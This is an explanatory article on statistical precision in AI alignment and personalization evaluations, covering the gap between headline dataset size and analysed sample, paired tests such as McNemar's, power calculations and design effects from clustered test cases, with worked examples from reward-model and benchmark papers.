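# Large datasets, small tests: sample size and statistical evidence in AI alignment and personalization papers

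## Why does a dataset's size say little about the precision of a test?

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, a 2025 paper on personalized language models, used 400 examples per benchmark in its AI-judged comparison of methods.

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people want. Personalization is the attempt to fit a system to one person's wishes rather than the average of everyone's. Researchers in both areas work mostly with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They collect large sets of judgments about which answers are better, train models on them, and then test whether a new method beats an old one. The headline size is the count featured most prominently in a paper, such as the number of users, conversations or preference pairs. The analysed sample is the set of test cases used in a given comparison between methods, where a test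 case is one scored unit, such as a prompt or a pair of answers. The precision of the comparison depends on the analysed sample, which can be a hundred times smaller than the headline size.

### What the papers measure

Much of this research turns on reward models. Developers train a reward model on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which of them a person or a model preferred. The model learns to give every answer a number. In the usual formulation, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, the numbers r₁ and r₂ for two answers translate into a predicted probability:

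P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs it has not seen before in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on pairs and 25% of the time on most of RewardBench 2, where the model has to find the one correct answer among four.

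When a method writes answers instead of scoring them, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer. The judge may be a person or a language model (an AI judge). Safety tests count refusals and harmful answers. In the system card released with its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones (over-refusal).

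Nearly all of these measures are averages of ones and zeros, where a one might mean that the judge preferred the answer or that the model refused. The same arithmetic therefore applies to them.

### From headline size to analysed sample

The number of examples shrinks most at the first step, because most of a large dataset goes into training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. They then tested the models on seven benchmarks built by other groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists the sizes of several: 16,038 pairs in PPE Preference, 1,865 test samples in RewardBench 2, and in JudgeBench 350 pairs of answers from one model and 270 from another. Collecting 400 million preference pairs instead of 40 million would not have made the JudgeBench scores any less noisy, because the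 number of test pairs would have been the same.

Even a dataset meant only for testing can shrink. *SESSE* (2026) presents a way to break an AI judge's verdict into smaller votes. It used 1,985 of the 2,985 pairs in the original RewardBench for development and kept the other 1,000 for all the results it reports.

Filters can remove much more of a dataset. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built one of the two test sets in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* from 33,000 conversations by 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots blind. They dropped users with fewer than five preference pairs, had a language model rate which queries left room for personal taste, and then kept only pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. That left 131 users and 1,338 pairs. Of those users, 89 were test users, and some of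 each test user's pairs had to serve as the history from which a method learns that user's taste. The Chatbot Arena accuracies in the paper's main table are all whole multiples of 1/284 or 1/568, so the comparison on this test set seems to rest on 284 or 568 judgments, depending on the method.

Each of those steps had a good reason. Researchers can't test personalization with a user who has only two recorded preferences, or with a pair on which everyone agrees. The filters make the test more relevant but less precise.

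Cost is another reason to test on only part of a dataset. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of over-refusal, has 80,000 prompts. For quick and cheap testing, it also offers a hard subset of 1,000, drawn at random from the prompts that at least three of a group of large models had refused. According to the paper, refusal rates on this subset are amplified, which raises the separate question of whether a subset can represent the full dataset. Human judges cost more than AI judges, so a human study that accompanies an AI-judged comparison will tend to be even smaller.

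Then there are ties. The accuracy of the *SESSE* method covers only the cases where its votes did not split evenly. With the small model Qwen2-VL-7B as judge, 21.3% of the 1,000 cases were ties, which leaves 787. The lost cases were also harder than the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, an ordinary single verdict was right 94.5% of the time where SESSE reached a decision and 69.5% of the time where it tied. Dropping ties therefore changes what the test measures as well as how precisely it does so. (The authors do give the ordinary verdict's accuracy on both groups, which is how a reader can tell.)

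Finally, authors split results by category. Malik and colleagues cut about 3,000 candidate prompts to 1,865, in six categories that range from 102 to 495 prompts. The category for following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", has 160. In that category, the Skywork model that leads their table overall scores 66.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 61.9%, a difference of about seven prompts.

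A large dataset still matters a great deal for training. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, reward models fine-tuned on the unfiltered Chatbot Arena data, about 23,000 training entries, reached 68% to 71% on the test users, while prompted AI judges built on the same Llama models reached at most 62% in the main comparison. A large dataset can also cover more languages and more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) identifies only one other open multilingual dataset of human preferences, which is mostly in English and Spanish. Its own dataset adds Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, and at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people differ over the same question. A paper may fairly advertise these merits, but they don't show how precisely it measured the gap between two methods.

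### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

Suppose a method wins 55% of 400 comparisons. With a fresh set of 400 cases of the same kind it would probably win a slightly different share, perhaps 53% or 58%. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble: the standard deviation of the score over many imagined repetitions of the test. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, it is

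SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here that gives √(0.55 × 0.45 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score, which here gives roughly 50.1% to 59.9%. The distance from the score to either end is called the half-width. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

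| Test cases | Standard error, score near 50% | 95% half-width, score near 50% | 95% half-width, score near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |

Halving the width takes four times as many cases because n is under a square root. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset behind the test. Pollsters rely on the same fact: a random sample of 1,000 people has almost the same margin of error in Belgium as in Brazil. On small tests, even these widths are too narrow, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using the simple interval with fewer than a few hundred cases.

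Ryan and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals, which many papers don't. On Chatbot Arena, these extend from about 4 to nearly 6 points on either side of the estimate. Adding their method to the largest fine-tuned reward model raised its accuracy there from 71.48% to 72.18%, which is two more correct judgments out of 284. They say that their gains for fine-tuned reward models fall within the confidence intervals, and they recommend the method mainly for prompted judges.

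In Liu and colleagues' results, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model beats the 1.7-billion version on six of the seven benchmarks but loses on JudgeBench, 69.5% to 72.9%. The smaller model may really be better at that kind of question. But a score near 70% has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.8 points on 350 pairs, and 3.6 points on all 620, so chance could easily produce the reversal.

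RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of its six category scores, so the 102 prompts in the smallest category count for as much as the 495 in the largest. If every category score were a simple accuracy near 50%, the confidence interval for that average would have a half-width of 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 if all 1,865 prompts were pooled. This loss of precision is equivalent to removing nearly 600 prompts from the pooled test.

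A p-value measures something narrower than an interval does. It is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed, if there is no true difference. If two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 55% to 45% would occur in about 5% of tests with 400 cases and about a third of tests with 100. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so 55% on 400 cases is borderline. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the methods are equally good.

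Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If a method's true win rate is 55%, a test with 400 cases will find a significant difference only about half the time, and one with 1,000 cases will find it nearly 90% of the time. "No significant difference" on a small test is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equal, because the test may have had little chance of detecting a difference.

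### Does a fixed benchmark have any sampling error?

One reasonable objection is that a benchmark score should have no margin of error, because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. If a model answers 1,300 of 1,865 correctly, that count is exact, and nobody sampled anything.

Miller (2024) replies in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that readers care about the skill behind the answers and rarely about those particular questions. Miller therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger "super-population" of questions that the test's makers might have used, and asks how much the score could have changed with a different draw. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of the same argument, calls this larger set the "question universe".

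*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The usual interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

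Even for someone who cares only about the fixed list of questions, a score is noisy, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this "prediction noise" and calls the noise from the choice of questions "data noise". The two variances add up to the total. Miller gives a toy case where a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, the choice of questions contributes 1/12 to the variance of a single score, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Fixing the questions removes only the 1/12, which narrows the confidence interval by less than a fifth. Real models may be more consistent than that, in which case fixing the questions would remove a larger share of the variance. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points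 out that evaluation pipelines often treat models as if they gave the same answer every time.

Papers on alignment and personalization are nearly always concerned with the wider claim. A method for "every user" is of little interest if it works only for the 89 users in a test set. And when researchers score a random sample from a larger benchmark to save money, the objection fails on its own terms, because the full benchmark is an actual larger population.

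A weakness of Miller's argument is that the super-population is hypothetical and nobody drew the benchmark from it at random. People wrote the questions, filtered them and threw some out by hand. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the selection of questions like these, but not for differences between them and the questions users really ask. The half-widths in the table are therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in a score when the claim extends beyond the benchmark.

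They also assume that each case is an independent draw, but ten pairs from one user, or one question translated into ten languages, carry less information than ten unrelated cases. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision as the actual sample. It equals the number of cases divided by the design effect, which is the factor by which this grouping multiplies the variance of the score.

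## How many test cases does a claimed difference need?

Detecting a true 5-point difference between two methods that score near 50% takes about 1,570 questions per method if the methods answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, about 620 can be enough, depending on how often only one method is right. Both figures assume independent cases, a 5% significance level and 80% power.

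### Separate cases for each method

The half-widths in the earlier table belong to single scores, and a difference between two scores contains the noise of both. Suppose method A answers n cases and method B answers n other cases, with true accuracies p_A and p_B. The two variances add up, so the standard error of the gap is

SE = √( (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n )

Call the true difference δ. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap also scatters around δ from one test to the next, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The test therefore has 80% power when that point falls exactly on the significance threshold:

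δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or δ = 2.80 SE

Putting in the formula for SE, squaring and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / δ²

Near 50%, the sum of the two variances is about 0.5. With δ = 0.05, n is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or 1,570 cases for each method. For 90% power, the 7.85 becomes 10.5.

### The same cases for both methods

Most papers run both methods on the same cases, which allows a paired comparison: an analysis of the case-by-case differences. Give each case +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these numbers is the gap in accuracy. Their variance depends on d, the share of cases on which exactly one method is right. Every such case has a squared value of 1 and every other case has 0, so the average square is d, and the variance is d − δ². Hence

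SE = √( (d − δ²) / n ) and n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

For a 5-point difference, this gives 620 cases if the methods disagree on 20% of them and about 1,250 if they disagree on 40%.

| True difference | Separate cases, per method | Same cases, 10% disagreement | Same cases, 20% | Same cases, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,840 | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 1,950 | 3,920 | 7,840 |
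| 3 points | 4,360 | 860 | 1,740 | 3,480 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 310 | 620 | 1,250 |

The unpaired column is roughly what the paired formula would give at 50% disagreement, because two methods that are each right half the time, independently of each other, disagree on half the questions. Real methods tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers d. In the rare case where each method succeeds mainly where the other fails, pairing widens the interval, as Bowyer and colleagues point out.

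*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that cases on which the methods agree give no evidence about which is better. A question that both get right would be just as likely if A were better as if B were. Agreements still affect the size of the gap. If A wins 50 disagreements and B wins 30, the evidence that A is better is equally strong in a test of 400 cases and in one of 4,000, but the gap is 5 points in the first and half a point in the second.

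The benefit of pairing varies widely. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tests models on the same 100 questions per language before and after fine-tuning, and its paired standard errors range from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. The required number of questions is proportional to the square of the standard error, so pairing reduces it by about 17% to 97%.

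A reader who doesn't know d can start from Wang's rule of thumb. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. Near 50% accuracy, this implies that the two models disagree on about 25% of cases. The half-width of a single score is therefore also a rough half-width for the paired gap, for example 4.9 points on 400 cases. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for matters of taste.

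### A worked example with 400 cases

Suppose that a paper tests two methods on the same 400 cases. Only A is right on 50 of them, only B is right on 30, both are right on 170, and both are wrong on 150. A therefore scores 55% and B scores 50%. The paired standard error is

√( 50 + 30 − (50 − 30)²/400 ) / 400 = √79 / 400 = 2.2 points

and the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. A may be better by a hair or by a great deal, but the interval excludes zero. Someone who treated the two scores as separate samples would get a standard error of 3.5 points and an interval from −1.9 to 11.9, and would call the same result inconclusive.

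McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired right-or-wrong scores, uses only the 80 disagreements. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin flip between them, so A should win about 40, with a standard deviation of √80 / 2, or 4.5. The usual statistic squares the imbalance and divides by the number of disagreements:

χ² = (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.025. Calculating the coin-flip probabilities exactly gives about 0.03. The exact calculation is safer when there are few disagreements, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that switches to it when there are fewer than 25.

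The choice between versions of the significance test rarely matters unless the p-value is close to 0.05. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found such a case on HellaSwag, a commonsense sentence-completion benchmark with 10,042 questions. Gemma 7B correctly answered 295 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong, and the reverse happened on 249. The p-value was 0.049 with the usual version and 0.054 with the exact one, a difference too small to justify changing one's view of the two models.

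For graded scores, such as marks from 1 to 10, there is no simple count of disagreements, but a paired bootstrap can test the difference. A computer draws 400 cases at random from the original 400, with repeats allowed, and records the average difference between the two methods. It keeps both methods' scores for each case together, because resampling them separately would lose the pairing. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded differences is the confidence interval, and the difference is significant if that interval excludes zero. For the worked example, this should give nearly the same interval as the formula. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 cases, the bootstrap and four variants of McNemar's test all had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%.

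### Overlapping intervals and missing counts

Many papers print a confidence interval around each method's score, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. In the worked example, the gap between A and B is significant even though their intervals overlap (50.1% to 59.9% for A and 45.1% to 54.9% for B).

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant, and this happens in unpaired comparisons too. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016), a guide to common misreadings, gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the p-value for the difference is 0.03. Checking for overlap adds the two half-widths, but independent errors partly cancel, so the margin of error for the difference is smaller than that sum. With 400 cases and scores near 50%, the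 intervals separate only when the gap reaches 9.8 points. An unpaired test needs a gap of 6.9 points for significance, and a paired test with 20% disagreement needs only 4.4.

The same guide adds that if one interval contains the other estimate, the difference is not significant. This rule holds for independent estimates but can fail for paired ones. If A and B are tested on the same 400 cases and disagree on 35, with A winning 25 and B winning 10, the gap is 3.75 points and each interval contains the other score, but the p-value is below 0.02. If the two 95% intervals don't overlap at all, the difference is significant whether or not the estimates are paired.

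The alignment paper *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) mixes methods for paired and independent samples. It looks for biases that language models act on without mentioning them, using 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs in the final stage of each experiment. It reports the smallest effects that McNemar's test could detect, which most papers don't do. But it computes its confidence intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent samples. Of the 52 biases it lists, with effects of 1.5 to 6 points, 17 have intervals that include zero, and some of those intervals are probably too wide.

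Published accuracies alone are not enough to tell whether two methods differ significantly on the same test cases. If a paper reports accuracies of 55% and 50% on 400 shared cases, the methods could disagree on anywhere from 5% to 95% of them. The gap would be 4.6 standard errors at 5% disagreement and 1.0 at 95%. Chandrahas had this problem when comparing nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Without results for each question, Chandrahas could only use an unpaired test, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas notes that a paired test would probably have left fewer gaps non-significant.

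### The smallest difference a test can detect

Often the number of cases is already fixed, by a benchmark or a budget. The useful question is then what the test could have found. Turned round, the paired formula gives the smallest detectable difference at 80% power:

δ ≈ 2.80 × √( d / n )

At 20% disagreement, the smallest detectable difference is about 12.5 points with 100 cases, 6.3 with 400, and 4.0 with 1,000. These figures leave out the small δ² term.

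A test can still detect smaller differences, but it is more likely to miss them. In the worked example, any observed gap above about 4.4 points would be significant, but a true difference of 5 points would produce a significant result only about 61% of the time, so the paper got its result partly by luck.

The smallest detectable difference on a benchmark varies with the methods being compared, because each pair has its own d. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* makes this point about systems that answer questions on long videos. Adding evidence to the prompt changed whether a system answered correctly on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. Choosing different video frames changed many more, so a 3.0-point gain from added evidence was stronger statistical evidence of an improvement than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions.

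*PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark with 322 test items, reports the smallest differences it can detect at a stricter 1% significance level. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so the smallest detectable difference among them is 3.6 points. The largest gap between any two is 2.8 points, which is below that limit. For a single language, with about 26 items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would have to differ by 34 points for the difference to be detectable, and the paper does not rank systems by language. More benchmarks could report these limits, since calculating them takes one line of arithmetic.

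Win rates fit the same formula. A head-to-head judgment without ties is a paired comparison in which every case is a disagreement, so d = 1. On 400 judgments the smallest detectable gap between wins and losses is 14 points, that is, a win rate of 57% against 43%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, writes the requirement in terms of the margin m by which the true win rate exceeds 50%. For 90% power it is

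n ≈ 2.63 / m²

Distinguishing a method's win rate from 50% with 90% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, requires about 730 judgments if the true rate is 56% and about 1,050 if it is 55%. At 80% power, a 55% win rate requires about 785, nearly twice the 400 examples per benchmark in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*.

### What researchers found when they checked

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave the classic statement of this problem in language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They collected claims of record results on GLUE, then a leading set of language-understanding tests, and used the usual rate of agreement between strong models to estimate the smallest difference each test could detect. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, the 1,725 test cases were enough to detect a gain of 1.62 points over the best model at the time,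 but the average claimed gain was 0.63. The detectable gain was 1.02 points on SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews with 1,821 cases, and the average claimed gain was 0.57. On WNLI, which has 147 cases, the detectable gain was 5.26 points and the average claimed gain was 1.72. At the same rate of agreement, detecting MRPC's average claimed gain would have taken about 11,400 cases.

On the other six datasets in their table, which are larger and have between 3,000 and 391,000 cases, the average claimed gain was above the detectable minimum. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of all the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. They had to estimate because they lacked the disagreement counts for these comparisons and most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. The percentages are therefore rough,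 but the shortfalls on the three small tests are too large for estimation error to explain.

Human evaluations were even smaller. Among 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer and 18% used more than 200. In simulations based on the more variable rating data, the most common design (100 items with three raters per item) had adequate power to detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

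Miller brought power analysis to the evaluation of modern language models with a paired formula that separates the two kinds of noise described earlier:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The σ² terms measure the randomness of each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, the answers add no noise, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller therefore concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

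Miller's example contains a mistake. It assumes scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes ω² equal to 1/12 and the answer about 727 questions. The example also assumes noiseless answers, which matters more. If each model gives a single right-or-wrong answer per question, each σ² term adds 1/6, and detecting the same 3-point difference takes about 3,600 questions. So 1,000 questions is a reasonable minimum when scores have little randomness, but far too few to detect small differences on an ordinary right-or-wrong test.

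Kotawala's 2026 study could use actual disagreement counts. It took the ten best models on MMLU-Pro from a public leaderboard and tested whether each could be separated from its neighbour in the ranking. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions, but four of the nine neighbouring pairs could not be separated.

| Ranks compared | Gap in points | Disagreements | p-value (exact) | Questions needed for 80% power |
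|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 360 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 778 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 3,134 | 0.00006 | 5,787 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1,471 | 0.008 | 13,086 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 2,888 | 0.87 | 2,727,127 |

The first two rows have nearly the same gap, but the second takes more than seven times as many questions because its models disagree more often. The models ranked 2 and 3 disagree on 3% of questions, and those ranked 5 and 6 on 26%. Wang's rule of thumb would predict a little over 20% for both pairs, which is about right for the second but much too high for the first. The names of the models in the first pair suggest that they are closely related. A new method and the baseline it modifies may well be closely related too, so it is better to count the disagreements than to guess.

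Kotawala calls a pair "unresolved" if its gap is less than 2.80 standard errors, which is stricter than the 1.96 needed for significance. Ranks 8 and 9 are unresolved even though their difference is significant (p = 0.008). The other three unresolved pairs are not significant. The worked example is also unresolved, since its gap is 2.25 standard errors, and resolving a 5-point difference at its rate of disagreement takes 620 cases.

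The label "unresolved" adds no information to the p-value, because power calculated from the observed gap is only the p-value in another form, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns and Kotawala acknowledges. The calculation becomes informative when researchers use a difference they chose beforehand, such as the smallest gain that would justify a method's extra cost. Used that way, the formula works on real data. For three pairs of models, Kotawala repeatedly drew the prescribed number of questions, and McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws.

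Kotawala also found that some power calculators can lead users to test about half as many questions as they need. Several common calculators handle only separate samples, and a user may try to adapt the result to paired data by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the methods' scores. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 questions, but this method gives 515 with three of the tools and formulas Kotawala tried, because their output leaves out a factor of two that the paired calculation needs.

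### Are small tests enough for large effects?

Developers often object that sample-size calculations are unnecessary when a change has an obvious effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which small samples can show.

A small test can be enough to detect a large difference. If a change fixes 12 of 50 tasks and breaks 2, the gap is 20 points and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.013. Six tasks fixed and none broken is enough for significance (p = 0.03), however many tasks the test contains. Large differences are also common when people compare whole models. Lee examined 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes per pair on Chatbot Arena. In the median pair, the better model won about 82% of the time, a difference that takes only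 26 judgments to detect with 90% power. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so the typical pair may be more closely matched.

The advice fails when differences are small. Six of Lee's 34 pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and the median pair among them needs about 500 judgments. Anthropic itself says that more mature agents may need larger tests to detect smaller effects. This usually applies to published methods too, because they are compared with a strong baseline. Their claimed gains are often a few points, and a 3-point gain on 50 tasks is a difference of 1.5 tasks.

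Lee suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin and then calculate the required sample, but a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in a pilot of 50 means the full test needs 731 judgments. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%. A true rate of 60% would require about 260 judgments, and a true rate of 52% about 6,600. A pilot can identify a very large effect, but it is little help in planning a test for a small one. If a small test shows a significant gain, the estimate will tend to exaggerate the true difference.

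In the most extreme version of the objection, a model solves an important open problem and nobody complains that the sample size is one, because the chance of success by luck was close to zero. Wang answers that this reasoning applies only to the first such success. Once several models can each solve some of the hard problems, a comparison between them is subject to the same noise as any other.

Small tests are weakest when the claim is that two methods are equally good, for instance that a cheaper method performs as well as a more expensive one. A small test can be enough to detect a large difference, but here the claim is that there is none. Suppose two methods disagree on 20% of cases and score exactly the same. The test needs about 1,920 cases for the 95% interval to rule out a true difference of more than 2 points in either direction. With 50 cases, the interval would extend more than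 12 points each way.

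## How much do test cases from the same user or source count?

Test cases from the same user tend to have similar results, so each new one partly repeats what the earlier ones showed. If the correlation within users is 0.2, four cases from each of 100 users provide about as much evidence as 250 independent cases, and forty from each provide only about as much as 455. The same is true of questions written from one template or about one passage. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

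### The design effect

Suppose a test has k users with m cases each, so that n = km. Write the score on case i of user j as

x_ij = μ + u_j + e_ij

Here μ is the true average score, u_j is the distance between user j's own average and μ, and e_ij is whatever is particular to the single case. Call the variance of u between users σ_u², the variance of e within users σ_e², and their sum σ². The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between users:

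ρ = σ_u² / σ²

It is also the correlation between two cases from the same user. The test's average score contains the average of n values of e but of only k values of u. Its variance is therefore

σ_u²/k + σ_e²/n = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n independent cases the variance would be σ²/n. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish set out in the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

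n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The standard error and the width of the confidence interval grow by a factor of the square root of the design effect. If some users contribute more cases than others, using the average number of cases per user gives a reasonable approximation of the design effect.

As m grows, n_eff approaches k/ρ. One user can therefore never be worth more than 1/ρ independent cases, which is five cases at a correlation of 0.2. For a test with 100 users, the effective sample sizes are:

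| Cases per user | Total cases | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 348 | 250 | 124 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 690 | 357 | 131 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,449 | 463 | 134 |
| Upper limit | – | 2,000 | 500 | 135 |

Researchers with a fixed number of test cases should therefore spread them over as many users as possible. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 400 texts, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and a correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval extends 4.3 points either way with ten texts from each of 40 people, and 9.3 points with 50 texts from each of eight people.

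When two methods are compared on the same cases, the relevant ρ is the correlation in the paired differences. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it this way. A user whose requests are hard for both methods lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect. The differences still reflect the tendency of some users to favour one method and others to favour the other. A paper that compares methods therefore needs to report ρ for the differences, not just for the scores.

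The worked example from the previous section had 400 cases, a 5-point gap and a 95% interval from 0.6 to 9.4. Suppose the cases came from 100 users with four cases each, and the correlation between paired differences from the same user is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 400 cases provide as much information as 250 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.2 to 2.8 points, and the interval widens to about −0.5 to 10.5. The p-value rises from 0.025 to about 0.075.

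The result is therefore no longer significant, even though the scores are the same. Any correlation above about 0.11 between cases from the same user would have brought zero into the interval. Detecting a true 5-point gap with 80% power would take about 990 cases from 250 users, or 620 users with one case each. The same correction applies to the personalization datasets PRISM and PersonalRewardBench, which also contain several preference pairs per user.

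### Templates, repositories and rules

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on two benchmarks by repeatedly drawing tests of the same size from a larger pool to see how much the scores vary.

The first benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates that each yield many variants with different details. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer 20 variants of each of 250 templates, then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems for each of four designs. All four designs had the same mix of difficulty levels. Coverage is the share of tests whose 95% interval contained the score on the full pool, so it should be 95%.

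| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, while the true spread more than tripled. What researchers would have called a 95% interval contained the right answer about half the time. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success between problems, so if the model could solve one variant of a template, it could usually solve the others.

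With ρ = 0.74, the textbook formula predicts that ten templates will give a standard deviation √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times as large as 100 templates. The measured ratio was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the 100 templates were drawn without repeats from a pool not much larger than 100, which made the baseline unusually stable and explains its 99% coverage. When Qiu added standard corrections for small pools, the predicted ratio rose to 3.49.

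Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 Python code repositories. Across 129 systems with public results, a median of 3.4% of the variance in outcomes lay between repositories. With 40 tasks drawn at random, the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two repositories raised it to 9.0, so those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. When all 40 came from one repository, the coverage of the ordinary interval fell from 95% to 83%. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly more precise score than drawing 40 at random. Clustering was presumably weaker here because two bugs in the same repository are far less alike than two copies of one word problem.

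Qiu warns that with ten templates, a difference of 10 points or more between candidate models can be noise. This is correct if each candidate is tested on a separate draw of problems. If both are tested on the same 100 problems, some of the template effect cancels out, but Qiu did not measure how much remains in the paired differences.

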